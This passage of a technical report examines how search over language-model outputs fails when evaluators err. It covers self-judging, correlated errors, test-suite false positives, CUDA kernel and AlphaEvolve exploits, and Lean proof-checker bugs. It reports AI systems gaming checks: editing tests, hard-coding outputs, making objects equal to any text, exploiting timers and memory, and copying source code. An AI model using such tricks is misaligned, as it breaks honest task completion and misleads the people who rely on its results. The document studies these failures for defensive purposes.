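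2. GPT-4 labels each set of remaining numbers three times as sure, maybe or impossible.
3. The wrapper converts the labels to scores and keeps the five best sets.
4. The wrapper repeats these steps until one number is left, and GPT-4 writes out the full equation.

The tree search solved 74% of 100 fairly hard puzzles, compared with 4% when GPT-4 wrote a single step-by-step answer. Keeping only one set at each step solved 45%. A perfect judge choosing among 100 step-by-step answers would have solved only 49%, with slightly more generated text than the tree search. About 60% of those answers had failed after the first step, and the tree search could drop such steps early.

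The puzzle suits a prompted evaluator unusually well. When two numbers remain, there are only six possible results: their sum, their product, two differences and two quotients. GPT-4 can try them all to check whether they can reach the target. When three numbers remain, there are up to 108 calculations, so the evaluator has to rely on a few trials and a rough judgment of whether the numbers are too big or too small.

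The generator mattered more than the evaluator in this experiment. With GPT-4 in both roles, the success rate was 74%. It fell to 64% when the weaker GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as evaluator, and to 31% when GPT-3.5 replaced it as generator instead.

In small crosswords, the evaluator sometimes rejected boards that were already correct. For example, GPT-4 took "agend", an obsolete word, for a misspelling. When Yao and colleagues turned off this pruning, the search found the correct board in 4 of 20 games, including 3 it had failed to solve with pruning. But pruning helped on average, raising the share of correct words from 41.5% to 60%.

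### Errors that the generator and evaluator share

Accepting a wrong answer can do more harm than rejecting a right one in a search that returns whatever its evaluator accepts. Suppose 70% of a generator's answers are right, and an evaluator accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 63 right and 6 wrong, so 91% of accepted answers are right. Now suppose the generator judges its own answers, and some of the misconceptions behind its wrong answers also lead it to accept them. If this raises the share of wrong answers it accepts to 60%, it accepts 18 of them, and only 78% of accepted answers are right.

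In general, with a for the share of right answers accepted and b for the share of wrong ones,

odds of being right after acceptance = odds before × a/b

The ratio a/b is 4.5 for the first evaluator and 1.5 for the second. An evaluator with a ratio of 1 gives no information.

Developers might try to fix this by having the model check each answer several times and taking the majority verdict. This removes errors that vary from check to check, but not errors that recur. Suppose half of the wrong answers contain a misconception that the model accepts every time, and it accepts the other half 20% of the time. It then accepts the same 60% of wrong answers overall. The table shows how many accepted answers are right.

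| Checks per answer | Every error varies between checks | Half of the wrong answers always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 78% |
| 5 | 98% | 81% |
| No limit | 100% | 82% |

Drawing more candidates can make the search less accurate. Suppose the wrapper checks each candidate many times and returns the one with the highest acceptance rate. A right answer passes about 90% of checks, but an answer with the misconception passes all of them. Such answers make up 15% of draws, so ten draws include at least one 80% of the time. The search would return a right answer about 20% of the time, compared with 70% for a single draw.

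### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, varied the accuracy of the evaluator directly. Their generator, Meta's 13-billion-parameter code model CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries and short programs for GSM8K problems. They simulated evaluators by scoring candidates against the correct result and reversing each score with a fixed probability. Tree search did worse than best-of-five when the evaluator was at most 80% accurate, and better once accuracy reached about 90%.

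That threshold is only a rough guide because the simulated errors were independent. A real evaluator can repeat the same error, so it may need to be more accurate than the threshold suggests. Even a perfect evaluator gave tree search a statistically significant lead on only one of the three datasets. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

CodeLlama was far below the threshold when it judged its own programs. Given a right and a wrong program, it scored the right one higher 58%, 49% and 62% of the time on the three datasets (guessing would give 50%). On the first dataset, using these scores to choose among five queries gave 57.5% accuracy, lower than the 62.3% from greedy decoding without search. GPT-4-Turbo made the right choice 76 to 94% of the time.

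In one setup, Chen and colleagues had CodeLlama revise its mathematics programs for up to ten rounds, guided by its own scores. It began adding explanations in English. The explanations had words in common with the problem, which tended to raise the score, but the programs no longer ran. Accuracy was 10.2%, compared with 39.4% for greedy decoding. So overoptimization can occur even when the generator and evaluator are the same network.

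*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgement with that of sound checkers, which are programs that never misjudge an answer. In one version of the experiment, GPT-4 proposed an answer, judged it, and revised it until it accepted one or had used 15 rounds. In a second version, a sound checker judged the answers, and its feedback to GPT-4 was only whether the answer was wrong. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. Another, Blocksworld, was to plan how to stack blocks. A disguised version of Blocksworld replaced its vocabulary with unrelated words. The first three columns of figures show the share of 100 problems solved. The last two come from a separate test of GPT-4 as a judge.

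| Task | One answer | GPT-4 judges | Sound checker judges | Right answers GPT-4 accepts | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 79% | 10% |
| Network colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 85% | 19% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 0.5% |

Self-judgement helped only in Blocksworld. In network colouring and disguised Blocksworld, it failed because GPT-4 rejected nearly all the right answers and replaced them with worse ones, not because it approved its own mistakes. For colouring, the ratio a/b was below 1, so an accepted answer was less likely to be right than a rejected one, although GPT-4 accepted only 30 of the 500 answers. Overall accuracy hides this fault. In disguised Blocksworld, the judge was right 80% of the time, mostly because most of the answers were wrong and it rejected almost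 everything.

The Game of 24 result is lower than the 74% from tree of thoughts, although both studies used GPT-4 on the same 100 puzzles. Differences between the two programs may explain the gap. In tree of thoughts, GPT-4 judged the few numbers left after each step, and the search compared many alternatives at each step, whereas here it judged complete expressions and the loop revised one answer at a time. The evaluator accounts for only part of the gap, because the loop solved just 36% even with a sound checker.

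### Using another model as the judge

Developers could use a different model as the evaluator, in the hope that it makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if models chose among wrong options at random. On another with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

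Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The questions may explain part of this agreement, since some wrong options mislead people as well as models. The cause matters little for a search if the evaluator picks the same wrong option as the generator.

These figures are not rates of false acceptance. Suppose an evaluator accepts any answer that matches its own, and it correctly answers half the questions the generator gets wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer as the generator on 60% of the rest, it accepts 30% of the generator's wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to the false acceptance rate, which counts shared wrong answers as a fraction of all cases where at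 least one model is wrong.

Adding more judges doesn't help on questions that all of them get wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all 37 models answered incorrectly. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an October test in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If a search drew one answer from each model, its candidates would nearly always include a correct answer, but voting would not reliably select it.

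Models may also favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. Each model tended to prefer its own summaries over the others'. For any two models, these preferences sum to more than they would if both judged by the same standard, so quality alone cannot explain them.

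A model may prefer its own text because it recognizes it. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at this, the models' preference for their own summaries rose and fell roughly in proportion. The researchers call this evidence for a causal link but not proof. The order of the summaries also affected the judgements. Swapping the two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

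If a model added the same bonus to the score of everything it wrote, its ranking of its own candidates would not change. The bonus would affect the ranking in a search that mixes candidates from several models. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a more worrying version, in which a model scores text higher the more closely it matches the model's own patterns. A search would then favour the model's most typical answers, much as in the translation experiments. Using a judge from another company may not avoid this, because models' training data overlaps.

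### Gains from many checks

The best evidence for self-judgement comes from a much larger search. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 answers to each question and checked each answer repeatedly. When several answers had nearly the same top score, the model compared them in pairs. The table gives the number of questions answered correctly.

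| Test | One answer | Most common of 200 answers | Self-judged search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

The search scored highest on all four tests, though each result comes from a single run and 15 AIME problems are too few for a precise estimate. On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 answers was right. The model accepted that answer in 98% of its checks, but accepted the most common wrong answer, which it had written 124 times, in only 36%. Taking the most common answer failed on this problem, and drawing more answers would not have helped, because the same wrong answer would still have been the most common.

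Zhao and colleagues also measured accuracy on only the questions for which at least one candidate was right. It rose as the number of candidates grew, even though the evaluator had more wrong answers to reject. They attribute this to larger pools being more likely to contain a right answer with clear and complete reasoning, which is easier to verify. The opposite happened in the invented example above, where the extra draws brought in answers that were wrong but convincing.

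The gains required a lot of computation and careful prompting. In the scaling tests, the model checked each of the 200 answers 50 times, for a total of 10,000 checks per question. Zhao and colleagues found that leading models judged answers poorly with simple prompts. The models did better when they first rewrote an answer as a formal proof, and when they could compare several answers, because a disagreement shows where a mistake might be.

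### Training a model to judge

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge proofs. When they asked an earlier version of their generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate evaluator easily found flaws.

Researchers had mathematicians grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained an evaluator to predict the grades. But the evaluator could predict a low grade correctly while inventing the faults it cited. So they trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real, and included its scores in the evaluator's reward. On held-out proofs, the second model's average score for the quality of the evaluator's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted grades were no less accurate.

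They then trained the generator to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. The proof's grade made up 76% of the reward, and the assessment's accuracy made up the other 24%. A flawed proof could therefore receive a higher reward if the assessment identified the flaw than if it rated the proof as correct.

In the final search, one model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and checked each proof 64 times. It revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

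A misconception that the model shares with its evaluator could pass all 64 checks as easily as one. The experts' grades suggest that this was rare here. Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems passed every check, and that the model usually identified the real flaw when a proof fell short. However, the three competitions had only 24 problems in total. Automated checks also replaced human grades entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues found that these checks agreed well with expert judgement, but any error the checks shared with the evaluator would have entered its training data.

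### When judging is easier than generating

Language models may struggle to check solutions even when checking is easy in theory. Network colouring is a textbook example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to verify, because a program only has to look at each connection once. When GPT-4 checked colourings, it invented connections and misreported colours.

Judging seems to be easier than generating when it takes only a few short, reliable steps, such as checking whether the last two numbers in the Game of 24 can make 24. It also seems easier when most wrong answers come from slips, since a model that loses a minus sign in one sample is unlikely to miss the error in all of dozens of checks. Comparing candidates helps in this case too, because different samples contain different slips.

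Judging an answer is probably no easier than producing one when a fact is missing from the model, such as the meaning of a rare word or a rule of Colombian law. Repeated checks then produce the same error. Summaries and other writing may contain no definite error to find, so the model's judgment depends largely on its preferences, and a search will select for text that matches them.

Better models don't clearly remove the problem. Later models judge better, at least in mathematics, than the 2023 models that Chen et al. and Stechly et al. tested. But Kim et al. found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so as models improve, a second model may have fewer errors to catch and be less likely to catch those that remain.

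Before developers trust a model to judge its own work, they can measure a and b on problems with known answers, preferably using candidates that the search selected.

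## Experiments on search checked by software tests

A learned evaluator may overrate an answer because it is long or sounds confident. A test suite runs the code and compares its output with the expected output, so the answer's style doesn't affect the result. In experiments, search against tests keeps finding correct programs at budgets where learned evaluators have stopped helping, but the experiments don't fully show that it is safe at any budget. Some wrong programs also pass, and a generator that can read the tests may write code that does nothing except pass them.

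### Pass-or-fail checks and graded scores

A pass-or-fail check gives every passing program the same score, so the search can stop at the first program that passes. A graded score, such as running speed, always leaves room for improvement, and a larger search returns programs with more extreme scores.

Suppose half of a generator's programs are correct, one in 1,000 passes the tests but tampers with the timer so that it appears to finish instantly, and the rest fail. If the wrapper returns the first program that passes, it returns a tampered one about 0.2% of the time, whatever the budget. If it returns the fastest program that passes, the chance of a tampered one grows with the budget and reaches 63% at 1,000 draws, much as the chance of returning the worthless top-scoring answer grew in the earlier example. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes a case where OpenAI's model o3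 had to write fast code and exploited the scoring instead.

*Scattered Forest Search* (Light, Wu and colleagues, 2024) guides a tree search by the number of tests each program passes, a graded score with a maximum. The generator revises its programs after seeing which visible tests failed, and separate hidden tests determine whether the final program counts as correct.

### Thousands of attempts per problem

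*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from language models and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. On a set of competitive programming problems, the success rate of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one answer to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

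For most models and tasks, the any-sample success rate c after k attempts roughly followed

c = exp(a·k^b)

where a and b are negative constants. The two DeepSeek results give b ≈ −0.21, and the curve through them predicts 27% for five attempts. The measured figure was 29.6%.

Selection without a reliable checker was much less successful. On MATH, the share of problems for which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried selecting an answer by majority voting, with a reward model and with a combination of the two, and the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting cannot select correct answers that are rare, but the reward model could in principle have selected some of them. The researchers also read 105 GSM8K solutions that ended in the answer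 marked correct and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, including most of those for problems the model rarely solved.

For the programming tasks, Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any program passed the benchmark's tests. The search was scored by its own evaluator, so a wrong program that passed counted as a success. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the same program could also pass on one run and fail on the next, which gave a search with 250 attempts many chances to pass by luck. The results were similar without those problems.

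### The limit set by false positives

Suppose a fraction p of the generator's programs is right and always passes, while a wrong program passes with probability f. On each draw, the wrapper accepts a right program with probability p, accepts a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f, or rejects the program and draws again. These probabilities are the same on every draw, so the probability that the accepted program is right is

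p / (p + (1 − p)·f)

however long the wrapper continues. This is the earlier formula for the odds after acceptance, with a = 1 and b = f.

| Share of wrong programs that pass (f) | p = 0.8 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 71% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 96% | 50% |
| 0.001 | Over 99.9% | 99.6% | 91% |

A larger budget makes the wrapper more likely to find a program to return, but it does not make that program more likely to be correct. On a single problem, the chance of returning a correct program rises towards the limit as the budget grows, and never falls. By contrast, Huang and colleagues saw the accuracy of best-of-n with a weak reward model fall below that of a single draw.

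The limit on f is lowest for problems the generator rarely solves, where a large search seems most useful. For 99% of accepted programs to be right, f must be no more than p/(99(1 − p)). That is about one in 400 when p is 0.2, but one in a million when p is one in 10,000. Few test suites are likely to be that strict, so the extra successes from very large searches most need a second check.

### Ordinary and extended test suites

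Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Their extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, have many more tests. They used the original tests as the evaluator and the extended tests as the standard of correctness. They sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

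In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote code that also rounded every number down to a whole number. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the code passed them, but it failed the extended tests, which included decimals. Other wrong programs dropped repeated items, mishandled an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, several models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write more fragile code. The formula provides a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. Even if wrong programs from every model pass equally often, a model that is right less often will have a larger share of wrong programs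 among those that pass.

On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, at least one in ten passing programs was wrong. These tasks accounted for most of the effect.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if returning a wrong program does harm. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HumanEval, they put 58% of tasks in an easy group, where the model was right 87% of the time, and the rest in a hard group, where it was right 13% of the time. A quarter of wrong programs passed the tests. The table uses these figures and counts a correct program as a gain of 1 and returning no program as 0.

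| Attempts allowed | Returns a right program | Returns a wrong program | Net gain if a wrong program costs 1 | Net gain if it costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| No limit | 72% | 28% | 0.43 | 0.15 |

The returns diminish because the easy tasks drop out first. Of the programs accepted on the first attempt, 84% are right. The tasks that reach a third attempt are nearly all hard, and only 42% of the programs accepted then are right. In the actual experiments, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models in the main comparison. With smaller penalties, the best number varied widely and was much higher for some models.

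### Tests that contradict the specification

In these experiments, f is the chance that the tests miss an ordinary mistake. It can be much higher if the generator has access to the tests' contents, since a program that looks up the expected outputs in a stored list will always pass.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models write such code. They altered the tests of existing coding problems so that no program could both follow the description and pass. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to return false for 7. They told the models to prioritize the description, to stop and report a faulty test, and not to edit the tests. Any pass was therefore an exploit. The models were able to read and edit the test files and had up to ten submissions, with feedback on failed tests.

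One version of the benchmark changes a single expected output. The rates below are for that version, on 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports that engineers checked.

| Developer | Model | Problems passed by an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 39% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 76% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |

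In the other version, which adds a test that contradicts an existing one, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. On competition problems that fit in a single file, GPT-5 exploited only 2.9% of the tests with one changed output.

The Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, some of which did not change the test files. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that counts as equal to any piece of text, so that two contradictory tests both passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once wrote a function that counted its own calls and gave a different answer on the second call.

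Small changes to the set-up had large effects:

| Change | Problems | Exploit rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Much stricter instructions | Competition problems, contradictory tests | GPT-5: 92% to 1% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12% |
| Several submissions instead of one | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Average of all models: 33% to 38% |

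The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. The last row is the closest to a search budget. Extra submissions led to more exploits, but they also raised the average pass rate on the unaltered problems from 80% to 83%.

These rates apply to tests that can't be passed honestly, so they don't show how often a model would exploit tests that it could pass honestly. But they show that a pass-or-fail check gives much less protection against wrong programs when the generator can tailor its output to the check. If the generator never sees the tests and its samples are independent, a wrong program passes only by luck.

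The models in these tests date from 2025, and later results suggest that the problem has continued. In 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, compared scores on versions of SWE-bench under the standard set-up, where models could gain access to known fixes, and under a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91.2% to 82.0% under the stricter set-up. The gap was larger for newer models than for older ones, although GPT models did not show the same increase. Cursor sells a competing model, but it reported that its own had the largest gap on one of the benchmarks.

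### Tests that reject correct code

Test suites can be impossible to satisfy honestly by accident. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of implementation. One suite imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed.
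- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

Most of these tests reject correct code, but a search can exploit only tests that accept wrong code. If no wrong program can pass, rejecting some correct ones only makes the search take longer. If some wrong programs do pass, rejecting correct ones also lowers the share of accepted programs that are right. With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, that share is 71% if every right program passes, but only 56% if half of them do. If no right program passes, every accepted program is wrong, as in ImpossibleBench.

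The audit provides little evidence of how often the tests accept wrong code, because it selected problems that a model tended to fail, and these would rarely include problems with very lenient tests. It also found that a model can pass by reproducing a memorized answer instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some published fixes. In one case, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter name that the tests required but the problem description did not state. The research organization Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

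OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the 731 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken.

This second audit did count tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The agents' review identified this as the problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and it was the engineers' most common choice of main problem in 9.4%. The f in the formula is a different quantity, the share of wrong programs that pass on a given task. A task with weak tests may have an f close to 1 for a common kind of incomplete fix, and a search that retries until something passes will tend to return that fix. Tasks that the filter didn't flag may also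 have weak tests.

### Larger, hidden and randomized tests

Larger test suites catch many wrong programs. Light and colleagues report that their search, using GPT-3.5, solved 87.2% of HumanEval tasks when judged by the original tests and 67.1% when judged by the extended ones. If the two runs were otherwise the same, about 23% of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. A larger suite raises the limit on accuracy by lowering f, but only if the new tests cover new situations. For example, adding tests with a hundred more lists of whole numbers would not have caught the program that rounded decimals.

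Hiding the tests from the models reduced exploits in ImpossibleBench to nearly zero. It also lowered their scores on the original problems, because they could no longer use the tests to work out what the code should do. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored those scores. Read-only access reduced exploits most for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly edited tests, but it did not stop models from writing special cases for the tests they could read.

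Hidden tests still guide the search if the wrapper uses them to choose a program. The generator cannot tailor programs to them, but false positives still limit the search. Developers can keep a second suite out of the search and run it once on the program the search returns. If they restart the search whenever that program fails, the second suite becomes part of the evaluator, and they need a third to measure the remaining errors.

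Hidden tests are less useful for identifying exploits after the fact. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems in a setting where they could easily hard-code the expected outputs or edit the test files. Held-out tests improved detection only minimally, while a language model that judged the agents' work did very well in clear cases. Such judges are less reliable on complicated tasks. In ImpossibleBench, they caught 86 to 89% of exploits on competition problems but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench problems. *ProgramBench* (2026) had models rebuild whole programs. When the three stronger models had internet access, a majority of nine judges flagged 20 to 36% of tasks as cheating, mostly for looking up source code. The judges disagreed with one another on 40 to 57% of tasks. Tests of behaviour cannot detect that a model looked up source code, since a copied program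 may work perfectly.

Random inputs should catch programs that store answers, because the generator has no access to the inputs in advance. If a program is wrong on 1% of inputs, 100 random inputs miss the fault 37% of the time and 1,000 almost never do. But a program that is wrong only on the number 7 would usually pass. Each new input also needs a correct output, which usually requires a correct reference program.

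There is little direct evidence on randomized inputs. The closest comes from the competitive programming problems that Brown and colleagues used, where many tests were made by automatically changing existing inputs. They describe these test suites as more thorough than earlier ones, with fewer wrong programs passing. But some of the changed inputs broke the problem's rules, for example by including a zero where the description required a positive number, and some tests accepted only one of several valid outputs. On 35 of the 122 problems they could check, at least one program listed as correct failed the tests.

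## Case reports of search against benchmarks, simulators and proof checkers

Several developers have run large searches for faster code or new mathematics, then reported how the search exploited their evaluator and how people noticed. These evaluators include timers, numerical calculations and proof checkers, which the experiments above did not cover.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built the AI CUDA Engineer to speed up machine-learning programs. Language models translated code from PyTorch, a widely used programming library, into CUDA kernels, small programs that run directly on Nvidia's chips. An evolutionary search then kept the best kernels and had the models write variations on them. The evaluator measured each kernel's speed and checked that its output was correct. In February 2025 the company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary PyTorch.

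Outsiders could check this claim because Robert Lange and his colleagues at Sakana AI released the kernels the search found. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that independent tests failed to confirm the speed-ups. Sakana AI then credited a reader with discovering that its system had cheated. The company's update, which *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces, describes a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

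Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes an exploit of this kind on KernelBench, the set of tasks that Sakana AI had used. The kernel does nothing, but it passes because the evaluation code reads the answer from memory that still holds the correct result from the original program. An empty kernel is also faster than any kernel that does the calculation, so a search for the fastest passing kernel will select an empty one whenever it finds one. In other cases, models wrote a real kernel but never called it.

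Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* presents a stricter benchmark, *robust-kbench*, which tests kernels with varied inputs and starting weights. Sakana AI also screens out tasks whose correct outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01. A kernel that outputs only zeros would pass such a task if the checker tolerates errors of 0.01.

Simple arithmetic can expose some exploits that a benchmark misses. If a kernel has to read 4 gigabytes of data on a chip that reads 2 terabytes per second, it needs at least 2 milliseconds. A measured time of 0.1 milliseconds would mean the kernel skipped work or the timer was wrong.

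### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical objects by writing programs. A language model modifies some of the best programs so far, and an evaluator, usually code that the user supplies, runs each new program and scores the result. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, mostly had each program run its own search for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scored the best object it found.

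One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of candidates. The np bound gives little protection here, because it applies to answers drawn from the language model, and these candidates come from search programs the model wrote.

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and beat it on several. For example, it found a way for 593 equal balls to touch a central ball in 11 dimensions without overlapping, one more than the previous record. It fell short of known results on some other problems.

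The first problem they tried went badly. They wanted a function f with a high value of

min₀≤t≤1 ∫ f(x)·f(x+t) dx / (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

which measures how much f overlaps with shifted copies of itself. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited the estimates and got an impossibly high score.

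For a simpler example, suppose an evaluator samples a function only at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at all of those points, so the evaluator estimates its integral as 1 and finds no negative values. Its true integral from 0 to 1 is 0, and it is negative on half of the interval. Georgiev and colleagues encountered loopholes of this type when an evaluator tested a condition such as positivity only at discrete points, and others when it relied on answers from a cheap language model.

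On related problems, they allowed only functions made of flat steps of equal width. A computer can integrate these functions exactly, because no behaviour is hidden between the sampled points. AlphaEvolve then improved several known bounds. The best functions still looked highly irregular, and one had 50,000 steps, so people could not have recognized the earlier cheating from a function's shape alone.

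The record with 593 balls needed a different safeguard. The evaluator added up the overlaps between balls, but rounding might keep the total from ever reaching exactly zero. The researchers relied on a mathematical argument that a total below about 10⁻²⁰ guarantees that an arrangement with no overlaps exists nearby.

The researchers took one AlphaEvolve result as far as a formal proof. The problem was to find small sets of points that contain a line in every direction in a finite version of three-dimensional space. AlphaEvolve found a construction, a second AI system called Deep Think wrote a proof, and AlphaProof turned the proof into one that a computer could check. The proofs in four and five dimensions were harder, and the researchers checked them by hand.

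### What a Lean proof guarantees

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, which is unrelated to CUDA kernels, checks every step. If the kernel works correctly, any formal statement whose proof it accepts follows from Lean's axioms. In that case, f in the false-positive formula is zero, and a larger search cannot make a wrong proof pass.

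A generator's output might still bypass the Lean kernel. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom therefore check proofs with Comparator, a program Lean's developers designed to withstand deliberate cheating.

| Way to cheat | Comparator's defence |
|---|---|
| Prove an easier theorem | Requires the statement to be identical to a trusted copy |
| Redefine a term in the statement | Requires all the definitions behind the statement to match the trusted copy |
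| Assume the result as an axiom | Permits only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Switch off the kernel or tamper with the verdict | Compiles the proof in a sandbox and runs all of it through the kernel again |

With a checker like this, an unsuccessful search returns nothing instead of a wrong proof. The benchmark consists of 68 open conjectures from a collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them with one attempt and a $300 budget per conjecture, while four other models resolved none. It resolved three more with further attempts and larger budgets. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

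Adamczewski and Bloom note that users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox. In July 2026 the kernel turned out to have a serious bug. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving or tripling whole numbers. The proof exploited the bug, according to an account by Lean's developers that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report with a minimal example.

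Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug could fool Comparator too. A separately written checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Running two checkers is therefore safer than running one, but it does not rule out a deliberate attack on both. The previous week, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that this earlier bug did not affect Comparator.

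The display on a user's screen is weaker evidence than a check by Comparator. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense next to the blue marks that normally indicate a checked proof. A bug in a function that cuts up text caused this, and the kernel was sound.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements maintained by Google DeepMind, calls such a mismatch a misformalization. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0, and the claim that n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n fails when n is 0. If a conjecture contained a slip like this, a search could disprove it at once, but the disproof would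 give no information about the intended problem.

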